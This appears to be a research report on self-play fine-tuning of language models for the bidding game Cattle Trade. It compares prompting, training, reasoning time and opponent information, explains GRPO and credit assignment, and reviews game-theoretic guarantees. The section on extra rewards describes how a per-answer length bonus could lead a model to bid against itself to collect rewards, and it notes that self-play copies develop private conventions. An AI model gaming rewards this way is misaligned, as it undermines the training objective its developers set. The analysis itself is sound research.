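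The opponents ran on a frozen copy of the untrained model, so this was fixed-opponent training. *Agent Bazaar* mentions self-play only as future work and does not test how the trained model would perform against opponents that keep adapting.

The experiment also doesn't really compare prompting with training, because the trained firm was still instructed to act as a price anchor. Training seems to have taught Qwen to carry out this instruction, which it had been given all along but could not follow. The model answered without writing out any reasoning, so it didn't improve by thinking longer. A player in Cattle Trade would have to learn to budget without such an instruction.

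### Social games

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), compares prompting with training more cleanly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on three hidden-identity games and tested it on those games and three held-out ones. For the prompting condition, GPT-5 read records of the untrained model's games and wrote that model a playbook for each game. The table gives win rates against Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model.

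| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with GPT-5's playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The playbook added about 6 points on average. On the trained games, imitating 292 games that stronger models had won produced about half of the gain from training, and reinforcement learning produced the rest. On the held-out games, imitation made no clear difference, so the gain there came from reinforcement learning.

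In the main method, the learning model held one seat, frozen copies of its supervised version filled its teammates' seats, and an unchanged Gemma-3-27B played the other team. He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 updates, the self-play model won 68.6% of the trained games, about the same as the main method at that point, even though it had not trained against Gemma. Near update 90, it collapsed into answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, and restarting did not help. The main method never collapsed in twelve runs.

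The improvement on held-out games is less certain than it looks in the table. The 54.4% comes from the best checkpoint of one run, which He and colleagues picked by its held-out results. A repeat of that run peaked at 51.4% and ended at 38.1%, no better than the untrained model. Ten runs with a lighter recipe averaged 45.8%, only 3 points above the playbook. The playbook had an advantage, since GPT-5 wrote one for each held-out game from records of that game, while the model never trained on those games. But training had a much larger advantage in effort, with 180 updates of 288 games each, or almost 52,000 games.

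He and colleagues also counted specific mistakes, which is closer to what the Cattle Trade proposal requires. In the held-out game Chameleon, players who know a secret word must not give it away, but the untrained model named it in 90% of its speeches. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 28%. Reinforcement learning then brought part of the mistake back, raising the share of players who gave the word itself as their clue from 5% to 20%. Invalid moves in the held-out games also rose from 0.6% to 5.9%, even though training penalized answers that the game could not parse. A model can evidently win more often while also making some mistakes more often.

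Cattle Trade's bluffs and trades may also be harder to improve this way. Across 17 competitive games, the trained models' ratings rose in hidden-identity games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining games, but did not change significantly in bluffing games. He and colleagues left out Bohnanza, a card-trading game that is probably the closest of the set to Cattle Trade, because its long games cost too much to run.

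### A prompt with 2,000 games behind it

Playbooks may have done badly in these comparisons because nobody put much work into them. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model plays with eight candidate prompts against an opponent using the default prompt, and the prompts that win most reliably are kept. The model then reviews some of the finished games and records lessons in a shared memory, merging those that agree and deleting pairs that contradict each other. The next generation of prompts draws on the remaining lessons. The best prompt is selected after five generations and 2,000 games.

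Xie and colleagues compared this with self-play training of Qwen2.5-7B on about 38,000 games. The table shows win rates against three other models.

| Game | Default prompt | Optimized prompt | Self-play training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation (trading resources) | 24.0% | 48.0% | 41.1% |
| TwoDollar (splitting two dollars) | 17.1% | 48.4% | 30.4% |
| Kuhn poker (poker with three cards) | 45.3% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
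| Briscola (a trick-taking card game) | 2.8% | 31.1% | 53.3% |
| SimpleTak (a board game) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Average | 20.9% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

The averages are nearly equal, but the optimized prompt did better at bargaining and poker, while training did better at Briscola and the board game. Cattle Trade combines bluffing and haggling with card counting, so it resembles both groups of games. The training results come from one trained model at its best checkpoint, whereas the prompt results are averaged over three separate attempts, so another training run could shift the comparison either way.

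Most of the improvement came from the memory. In tests with GPT-4o mini on three of the games, selecting prompts by tournament alone raised the average win rate from 23.8% to 27.1%, and adding the memory raised it to 48.1%. One lesson for SimpleNegotiation was that the two players value resources differently, which is not in the rules. This may be why Xie and colleagues gained so much more from prompting than He, Zhou and Sap, whose models rewrote the playbook each round but did not improve in the later rounds.

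Xie and colleagues also gave the prompts and lessons that GPT-4o mini had developed to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest player in Cattle Trade. It improved in all three games they tried, including by 35 points in TwoDollar. The stronger Grok 4 Fast gained in TwoDollar but got worse at Briscola and Kuhn poker, where it had already been playing well. So a better prompt might help Flash Lite, the model that overbids most, though none of these games tests whether a player stays within a budget.

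### Thinking longer

An experimenter can also let the model reason for longer before it acts, without changing the advice or the parameters. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three negotiation games in English, German and Italian. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's average score rose from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at almost four times the cost. Claude 4's score rose from 62.6 to 86.6.

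The open-weight results are harder to use. With reasoning on, Qwen-3 80B rose from 19.0 to 75.0, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 35.7 to 15.1. But turning reasoning on meant switching to a version of each model that had gone through extra training, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of thinking time from that of fine-tuning. Nemotron Nano 9B used the same parameters with reasoning on and off, and gained only 4.4 points. It is also the closest in size to the models that a first Cattle Trade experiment would train. More than half of its reasoning traces repeated the same step at least three times.

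The score multiplies the quality of a result by the share of games that a model finishes without breaking the rules, so part of the gain may come from fewer illegal moves. That would be encouraging for efforts to reduce overbidding, which is also a failure to check a move against the rules. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that a large commercial model might correct this failure with more thinking time, but there is little sign that a small open-weight model would.

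### Knowing more about the other side

What an agent knows about its opponents matters too. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) kept the models, rules and instructions fixed and changed only how much each agent learned about the others' values and costs. It tested ten recent models in resource trading, bargaining over a single item, and auctions with three buyers and three sellers.

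More information often made the auctions worse. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact figures. Grok 4.7's gains fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, so pairs who could both have profited failed to trade. In resource trading, the effect depended on the model. Exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum and lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. A prompt that fixes one model's play may therefore worsen another's, so anyone testing a new Cattle Trade prompt would have to test it on each model.

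In the bargaining games, Claude Sonnet 5 made a mistake much like overbidding. It sometimes tried to accept a price that would leave it worse off than no deal, although it was always told its own limit. It did so in 8.9% of negotiations when it was told nothing specific about the other side's limit, in 5.6% when it was told only that a profitable deal existed, and in none when it was told the exact figure. Erdogan and colleagues therefore removed the mistake without training, by adding one number to the prompt. Overbidding might not be confined to small, cheap models, since Sonnet 5 is much newer than any model in the Cattle Trade study.

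Real opponents rarely reveal their limits, and bluffing in Cattle Trade depends on hidden money. But the game's prompt could include other facts without ruining the bluff. It could include a note to the leading bidder that it is in the lead and will win if everyone passes, or a running estimate of each rival's money, like the one TrackerAgent keeps.

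## How does self-play fine-tuning work, step by step?

Self-play training repeats a cycle of games and updates several hundred times. Each update reinforces play that led to a better-than-expected result. The hard part is estimating what result to expect and working out which of the many decisions in a game deserve credit for the actual result.

### One training cycle

Liu and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and a resource-trading game. Their software picks one of these games at random and prompts the model as the first player. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The software extracts the move, ignores the reasoning, updates the game and prompts the same model as the second player, with that player's own cards and instructions. When the game ends, the winning player gets a reward of +1 and the losing player gets −1. A draw gives both players 0.

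Many games run in parallel, and after each update the model plays a new batch. Each update used 128 samples, and a full run of 400 updates took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips for a four-billion-parameter model.

Both players share the same parameters, so any improvement also makes the opponent stronger. The win rate during training therefore doesn't measure progress. At update 16, the model won 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier, and at update 384 it won 50.9%, although it was getting much better against outside opponents.

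### Another method with the same name

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) use the term "self-play fine-tuning" for a method called SPIN. SPIN starts with a set of questions and good answers. In principle people write these answers, but in the experiments an OpenAI model had written them. The current model answers the same questions, and training then makes the next model favor the reference answers over the current model's answers. The next model writes the answers for the following round. At no point does the model play a game with rules and a score.

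The "opponent" in SPIN is therefore an earlier model whose answers the new one learns to avoid. Training stops having any effect once the model's answers match the reference answers, so the model can only become as good as the reference answers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Removing overbidding with SPIN would require records of a player that never overbids, which ordinary self-play does not need.

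### From a result to a change in the model

The trainer works out how to change the parameters with a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J = E [ Σₚ Σₜ Aₚ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ, p) ]

- J is the reward the model can expect, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it fastest.
- E is an average over games.
- p is a seat, and t runs over the turns on which that seat moved.
- sₜ is the text the model received on turn t, and yₜ is its whole response, including the reasoning.
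- π(yₜ | sₜ, p) is the probability that the model gives to that response.
- Aₚ is the advantage, or how much better seat p did than expected.

The update makes every response from that seat more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update changes the reasoning along with the move. The formula does not measure the quality of the reasoning, so if a confused argument precedes a winning move, training reinforces both.

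### A baseline for each seat

The simplest choice is to use the reward itself as the advantage, so that every response in a won game gets +1 and every response in a lost game gets −1. This works badly when one seat has an easier job. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the rewards, called a baseline, for each seat in each game. They call the method role-conditioned advantage estimation:

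bₚ ← 0.95 bₚ + 0.05 Rₚ

Aₚ = Rₚ − bₚ

Rₚ is seat p's reward in the latest game, and bₚ is that seat's baseline. With these weights, the baseline mostly reflects about the last 20 games.

By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of the self-play games and the second player 37.6%. If those figures came from a single game in which moving first helps, the first player's expected reward would be 0.624 − 0.376, or about 0.25, and the second player's would be about −0.25. The table shows the resulting advantages.

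| Result | Without a baseline | With seat baselines |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.75 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.25 |
| Second player wins | +1 | +1.25 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.75 |

An unlikely win now counts for more than an expected one. Without the baselines, the first player's responses would get an average push of +0.25 whether or not they were good. Over endless games those pushes would cancel out, because they would act on all the model's responses in proportion to how often it gives them. In a batch of 128 they do not cancel, and they add noise to the update. (In the published algorithm, the baseline absorbs the new result just before the subtraction, which makes every advantage 5% smaller.)

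The real figures, which combine all three games, show why the average has to keep updating. At the start of training, the first player won only 42.7% of games, so its baseline would have been about −0.15.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two rewards always sum to zero. A single baseline that averages rewards across both seats would therefore be zero, and subtracting it would change nothing.

These baselines prevent "thinking collapse". When Liu and colleagues removed them, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it answered with little more than the word "bet". Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. They report that the collapse happened somewhere between 100 and 200 updates. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the average score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

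They blame the collapse on noisy updates, and the updates were indeed erratic before they shrank to nearly nothing. But noise alone does not explain why the model lost its reasoning rather than something else. Seat baselines prevented the collapse, but other ways to reduce noise, such as larger batches, were not part of the comparison and might also have worked.

### Comparing answers within a group

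*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a different way to estimate what to expect, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO saves that memory by having the model answer the same question many times (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and comparing each answer with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

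If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that drops these groups.

For each token, GRPO then maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − βD

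where ρ is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio starts at 1 and moves as the trainer updates the model. With ε at 0.2, a batch stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%, or down once it has fallen by 20%. This prevents a few lucky games from changing the model too much. The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting from the original model.

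The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Each token in a long answer therefore counts for less, so a long losing answer is penalized less per token than a short one. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all the group's tokens at once. Liu and colleagues do not divide by length at all, to avoid the same bias.

### Credit for each turn

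GRPO was designed for single answers, but a game has many turns. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to self-play in tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game that pays both players a point for each card they play correctly. They started by treating all the records from one game as a group and giving every turn the same credit, based on the total reward. They then made two changes.

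The first is to credit each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards. For turn k of a game with K turns, the trainer adds up

Rₖ = rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r(K)

and subtracts the average of all these sums in the group. The table applies this to two games of three turns each, leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: rewards | +1 | −3 | +1 |
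| Game A: same credit for every turn | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Game A: credit for later rewards only | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Game B: rewards | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Game B: same credit for every turn | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Game B: credit for later rewards only | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In game A, the player blundered on turn 2 and recovered on turn 3. Equal credit discourages the recovery as much as the blunder, while the new method encourages the recovery and assigns most of the penalty to turn 2. The new method still discourages turn 1, even though that turn earned a point, because the blunder came afterwards. One game isn't enough to determine whether turn 1 led to the blunder. That requires many games with different second turns.

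*DeepSeekMath* had already tried step-by-step rewards, but it subtracted the average reward before adding up the rewards from each step onward. Suppose that every game in the group gives rewards of 0, 0 and 3 over three turns. The games went equally well, so there is nothing to learn, and adding up first correctly gives each turn zero credit. Subtracting the average reward of 1 first gives the turns 0, +1 and +2. But adding up first has a similar flaw when the rewards come early. If every game gives 3, 0 and 0, the turns get +2, −1 and −1, and the last two look bad only because the reward came before them.

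Yuan and colleagues' second change is to compute the average separately for each seat. This works like the seat baselines above, except that the average comes from the current batch instead of a running record.

### How much do these changes help?

Yuan and colleagues removed each change in turn and retrained. The table shows some of their results, on a scale where 100 is the best possible play. Where there are two numbers, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second. Leduc Hold'em is a larger poker game that the model had not trained on.

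| Trained on | Tested on | Both changes | Same credit for every turn | One average for both seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 74.6 / 24.2 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| Three-card poker | Three-card poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 92.5 / 21.0 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Three-card poker | Leduc Hold'em | 63.9 / 62.1 | 32.3 / 31.2 | 35.7 / 21.5 |
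| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |

*MARSHAL* describes both changes as essential, but its results are mixed. On the games the models trained on, removing a change usually made little difference and twice raised the first-mover score by a fair amount. The large drops in score were mostly on games they had not trained on. Separate averages matter least in Mini Hanabi, as one would expect, since both players get the same reward.

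The results for turn-by-turn credit are also hard to explain. Tic-tac-toe and poker give a reward only at the end, so the same game reward follows every turn. In those games, turn-by-turn credit should affect only the credit for small extra rewards, such as those for writing a valid answer.

A stronger test replaced the whole method with Liu and colleagues' seat baselines, which give every turn the same credit, and trained on all three games. Scores fell from 54.3 to 24.9 in Mini Hanabi and from 54.6 to 6.1 in Leduc Hold'em, but rose slightly in three-card poker, from 40.1 to 42.1. The Mini Hanabi and three-card poker results fit the idea that turn-by-turn credit matters when a game gives rewards during play. That idea doesn't explain the drop in Leduc Hold'em, which gives rewards only at the end.

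Yuan and colleagues also replaced self-play with fixed-opponent training. The tic-tac-toe model got better at tic-tac-toe, scoring 88.0 when it moved first, but worse at Connect Four, where its score fell from 30.7 to 20.4. The poker model scored zero on every game except three-card poker. Yuan and colleagues call this a collapse of strategy. However, the poker model lost every tic-tac-toe game, whether it moved first or second. Even a random player would be unlikely to do that, so the model may have stopped producing valid moves.

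### Extra rewards and what they distort

Training runs usually include rewards or penalties unrelated to winning. Each solves a practical problem but could interfere with attempts to remove overbidding or self-bidding.

**Format rewards** keep the answers readable by the game software. Yuan and colleagues give a reward of 0.05 for each valid answer and deduct 10 for an invalid one, which also ends the game. A player can earn at most 4 from the game itself, so early in training, avoiding invalid answers matters far more than playing well. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves out format rewards because they can discourage a model from trying new approaches.

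Cattle Trade may not need such a reward, since fewer than 1% of the tested models' answers had a faulty format. But its software repairs many errors, for example by rounding a bid of 85 down to 80 or replacing an impossible trade target with the first possible one. If the model then wins, training reinforces the text it wrote rather than the move the software made. Anyone who trains on Cattle Trade would have to switch off these repairs or exclude the repaired answers from the update.

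**Length penalties** discourage a model from rambling until it runs out of space. Yuan and colleagues' version is a bonus for short answers, worth 0.5 for an answer of 11 tokens and falling steadily to zero at 2,048 tokens. Without it, the average answer grew from 1,700 to 1,954 tokens, and the share of Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong answers rose from 9.6% to 20.4%. Doubling the bonus changed the results fairly little.

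In Cattle Trade, however, such a bonus could strongly encourage a model to bid against itself, because a player receives the bonus for every answer and can create more turns by raising its own bid. In the auction where DeepSeek v3.2 bid against itself for 49 rounds, short valid answers would have earned it up to 49 × 0.55, or about 27 points, while winning the whole game might be worth 4. A fixed limit on length, or a penalty that applies only to very long answers, would avoid this.

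**Drift penalties** charge the model for moving away from its original behavior, which helps to preserve its language and general skills. If q is the original model's probability for a token and π is the new one, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the drift as

D = q/π − log(q/π) − 1

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so it never rewards the model for drifting, whereas Karten, Crow and Jin's penalty initially did. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies D by 0.04, and Yuan and colleagues multiply it by 0.2. Liu and colleagues use no drift penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omit it, the former to encourage exploration.

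The penalty makes both good and bad habits harder to remove, especially common ones. Eliminating a choice that the original model made 1% of the time gives an average drift of only 0.01, while cutting a choice from 75% to 5% gives about 1.13. A drift penalty would therefore hardly hinder the removal of overbidding, but it could slow the removal of self-bidding in a model like DeepSeek v3.2.

**Low-rank adapters** (LoRA) limit drift in another way and save memory. The trainer freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them, built from two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This allows training on cheaper hardware but restricts what the model can learn, so if a run with adapters failed to remove overbidding, the adapters might be the reason. Liu and colleagues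 list such adapters as a limitation of earlier self-play work and update every parameter instead.

### What would have to change for Cattle Trade?

Cattle Trade is a much longer game than any of these. Each player makes about 180 calls to the model per game, including calls to update its notes, judging by Müller and Müller's token counts. Even at the end of Liu and colleagues' training, games averaged fewer than ten moves, counting both players. Yuan and colleagues studied only two-player games. They expect that with more players it will be harder to assign credit, keep the opponents varied and learn while everyone else is changing.

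The trainer would first have to turn the final score into a reward. The prompt in Cattle Trade doesn't determine how, because it gives the model two goals, winning and maximizing its expected score. These can conflict when a player must choose between a safe lead and a gamble on another set. If the reward were the raw score, a few lucky games would dominate a batch, since Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from zero to more than 10,000. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else avoids that problem but treats a close second the same as a distant last. A reward based on finishing position uses more information about the result, but a player may learn from it to protect second place.

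With a reward of 1 for winning and four equal copies of the model playing, each seat's baseline would be about 0.25, so a win would give an advantage of +0.75 and a loss −0.25. Keeping a separate baseline for each seat may not reduce the noise much, because Müller and Müller found no systematic seat advantage for strong models. They suspect that the order of the deck matters more, but have not tested this. A trainer could account for deck order by borrowing GRPO's idea of repeating the question. The model would play the same shuffled deck several times, and the trainer would compare each result with the average for that seat and deck.

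Assigning credit over 180 decisions is harder. If the only reward comes at the end, Yuan and colleagues' turn-by-turn method gives all 180 the same credit. But a player can't lose a completed set, so the trainer could reward each increase in the score as it happens. A player who completes the horses would get 1,000 points at once. Completing the donkeys as well raises the score to (1,000 + 500) × 2 = 3,000, so the second reward would be 2,000. The rewards add up to the final score, and decisions made after the horses were completed would get no credit for them. Late turns would then have less reward left to gain, so the baseline would also have to depend on the stage of the game. Otherwise, the trainer would repeat the mistake in the example with rewards of 3, 0 and 0.

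Even this would not single out an overbid, which does not immediately change the score. Overbids are also rare, and the policy gradient corrects rare mistakes slowly. For a choice between two options, the average correction is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the mistake's probability. A mistake with a probability of 1% therefore gets about one twenty-fifth of the correction that an equally harmful mistake with a probability of 50% gets. Self-play might well reduce a frequent, harmful mistake long before it visibly reduces overbidding.

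Shorter games would require fewer model calls. The Cattle Trade software includes a two-player version with three animals and sets of two cards, which takes about 50 model calls in total. The faster auction mode would also save calls, but it corrects overbids, so a model could not learn from their consequences.

The last change is to vary the opponents. If the current model fills all four seats, it faces only one style of play at a time and may lose the ability to handle a style it no longer uses. A common remedy is to save copies of the model during training and draw some of the opponents from them. The trainer would update the model only on the seats that the current version plays, so a game against three old copies would provide a quarter as much training data as full self-play. The baselines would also have to account for the opponents, because early copies are easier to beat than recent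 ones.

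## What should self-play be expected to achieve in a game like this?

Self-play should make a model better at Cattle Trade, but game theory does not guarantee that it will remove overbidding or self-bidding. The strong guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games. In a four-player game, the remaining guarantee covers only moves that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponents do, and it isn't clear that overbidding or self-bidding is such a move.

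### What theory guarantees for two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least tie on average against any opponent, provided the players alternate seats (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, on the poker program Pluribus). If two players independently find different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium together. But an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed not to lose on average. Someone who picks rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each will only tie on average with an opponent who always picks rock.

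Self-play can find such a strategy if both players keep their regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, in every round. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, restates the classic theorem: if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the average of all the strategies they have played is within 2ε of an equilibrium, so neither could gain more than 2ε by switching. One simple learning rule, regret matching, plays each action in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it before. It keeps the average regret below

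Δ√A / √T

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, A is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.035. Halving that bound takes four times as many rounds.

### Why plain self-play can go in circles

The theorem applies to the average of all the strategies played, and the latest strategy may never converge. Suppose each new version of a player learns the best reply to the version before it. If one version always picks rock, the next will always pick paper, the one after that scissors, and the fourth rock again. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that this procedure can fail even in games without hidden information.

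Self-play can still cycle when it learns in smaller steps. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of gradual learning rules keeps returning close to earlier strategies in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) notes that the average strategy can approach the equilibrium while the current strategy circles around it. But language model trainers normally keep one checkpoint, whereas playing the average strategy would mean storing every version and picking one at random at the start of each game.

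A win rate against copies cannot reveal this problem, because two copies that always pick rock always tie. Researchers therefore measure exploitability, which *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) defines as the average winnings of the best possible opponent when it plays half its games in each seat. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A player at the equilibrium has an exploitability of zero.

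High exploitability can go unnoticed for a while. Brown and Sandholm point out that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top human players, who then learned to beat the programs. They suggest the reason may be that the training methods are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Several methods can stop the cycling. In fictitious play, each new version learns the best reply to a mixture of all earlier versions, and the exploitability of the mixture falls towards zero. But according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the learner wastes many games on old opponents too weak to teach it much. One refinement is to play the hardest old opponents more often, and another is to favor those about as strong as the learner.

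Regularization is a simpler method, in which the trainer penalizes the model for moving away from a reference strategy, often random play. This keeps the model from shifting to extreme strategies. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method of this kind approaches a regularized equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that some version of the strategy during training gets close to that equilibrium, though not necessarily the last.

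The simple methods also do well in practice. Rudolph and colleagues trained agents 7,000 times on five two-player games, including a version of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Ordinary policy-gradient methods with well-chosen settings matched or beat methods built on fictitious play and other game-theoretic algorithms. The settings that worked rewarded random play more than is usual in single-agent training. The players were small neural networks, not language models, but the result suggests that self-play on a two-player game does not need an elaborate algorithm.

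The drift penalty used in some language-model training has the same mathematical form, with the original model as the reference strategy, so it may also reduce cycling.

### What changes with four players

In Cattle Trade, the sum of the players' scores depends on how they divide the sets. The ten complete sets are worth 3,850 points, so a player who completed all of them would score 38,500. If four players split them as evenly as possible, their scores would add up to at most 11,250. A trainer could make the total constant by giving the winner 1 and everyone else 0, or by subtracting the table's average score from each player's.

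Making the scores sum to zero would not bring back the guarantee. Brown and Sandholm point out that anyone can turn a two-player game that is not zero-sum into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no decisions and whose score offsets the others' combined gains or losses. The two original players face the same problem as before, so a game with three or more players is no easier to solve when its scores sum to zero.

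*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how self-play can fail, using a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two players in the majority gain ½ each and the third loses 1. The game is zero-sum and treats all players alike, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose 0 or for everyone to choose 1. A model that learned to choose 0 by playing against copies of itself will lose 1 per round against two opponents who always choose 1. If it chose at random, it would still lose ½ per round on average. Only a player that observes its opponents and adapts to them can avoid the loss.

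Ge and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, no strategy, including one that adapts, secures an equal share of the winnings against opponents whose strategies differ from each other, even if those strategies never change. A fine-tuned model at a Cattle Trade table with three unfamiliar opponents would be in that position. It can adapt during a game by reading the recent events and its own notes, but its parameters no longer change.

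*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a three-player game that is more like Cattle Trade. Two players can attack each other or attack a third, who can defend or relax. If the two attack each other, the third can relax safely, and no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if both attack the third player while it relaxes, it loses to each of them. MacQueen and Wright call the gap between a strategy's result in training and its worst result against new opponents its vulnerability. A Cattle Trade player that spends all its money could be vulnerable in the same way. Spending everything would do little harm against copies that rarely issue trade challenges, but the player would lose its animals to opponents that challenge it whenever it has no money.

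Copies of a model that train together can also develop conventions that other players do not share. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program trained by self-play for the board game Diplomacy, which did well against copies of itself but poorly against humanlike players. Language models can develop such conventions too, even in a two-player zero-sum game. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, a model learned to write down its opponent's share where the rules required its own. This worked with its copy but failed with GPT-4.

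Exploitability also means less in these games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) extends it to any number of players by averaging how much each could gain by changing strategy alone. A value of zero still indicates an equilibrium, but it no longer means that a player is safe against unfamiliar opponents, as the game with 0s and 1s shows.

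### Pluribus: strong play without a guarantee

Self-play can still produce excellent players. Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves and using no records of human games. This training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the time. During real games, Pluribus also searched for better moves than the ones it had learned.

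Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands against thirteen professionals, five at a time. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5 (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). In another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands. Brown and Sandholm did not claim to have found an equilibrium. They argued that with six players it isn't clear that one should want to play an equilibrium, and they aimed instead to beat strong humans.

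Early in training, Pluribus sometimes "limped", which means matching the big blind instead of raising or folding. Most professionals consider this a mistake for every player except the one who has already paid half the big blind. Pluribus gradually stopped limping without being instructed to. This is the closest historical parallel to training away a failure in Cattle Trade.

The parallel has limits because Pluribus learned differently. After each practice hand, its algorithm calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, so it could learn that limping was bad by comparing it with raising and folding in the same hand. A language model trained with a policy gradient learns only from the actions it took, and a Cattle Trade game has far more decisions between a mistake and the final result than a poker hand does.

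Poker may also suit self-play unusually well. MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play produces strategies with limited vulnerability when a game is close to a set of separate two-player contests and its equilibria are also nearly equilibria of each contest. Their experiments suggest that self-play in a small poker game settles on strategies that roughly meet these conditions. In Cattle Trade, a trade challenge is a two-player contest, but the money one player pays another in an auction may fund a challenge against a third. Nobody has tested how close Cattle Trade comes to meeting the conditions.

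### Which mistakes must disappear?

Gibson proved a weaker guarantee that holds for any number of players. Common regret-minimizing methods stop using strictly dominated strategies, which are those where some other strategy does better against everything the opponents might do. They also stop using strategies that become dominated once the opponents have given up their own dominated ones. Avoiding these errors may be enough for decent play, since removing them was enough to win a mock tournament in a small poker game.

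Whether self-play eliminates dominated moves depends on the learning method, and low regret alone does not guarantee it. Gibson gives an example in which a player makes a dominated move a quarter of the time and still has no regret. The player's moves match the opponent's so well that they earn an average of 1.25 per round, while the best fixed move would have earned 1. Nobody has proved that the policy-gradient methods used on language models eliminate dominated moves in a game like Cattle Trade.

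Even if they did, overbidding and self-bidding might survive, because neither is strictly dominated. If an auctioneer always uses the buy-right, keeping the card and paying the highest bidder the amount of the bid, a higher bid always earns more, even if the bidder could never have paid it. Such an auctioneer plays badly, so both mistakes might become dominated once training removes bad auctioneers, though this is conjecture.

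### What a self-bid costs

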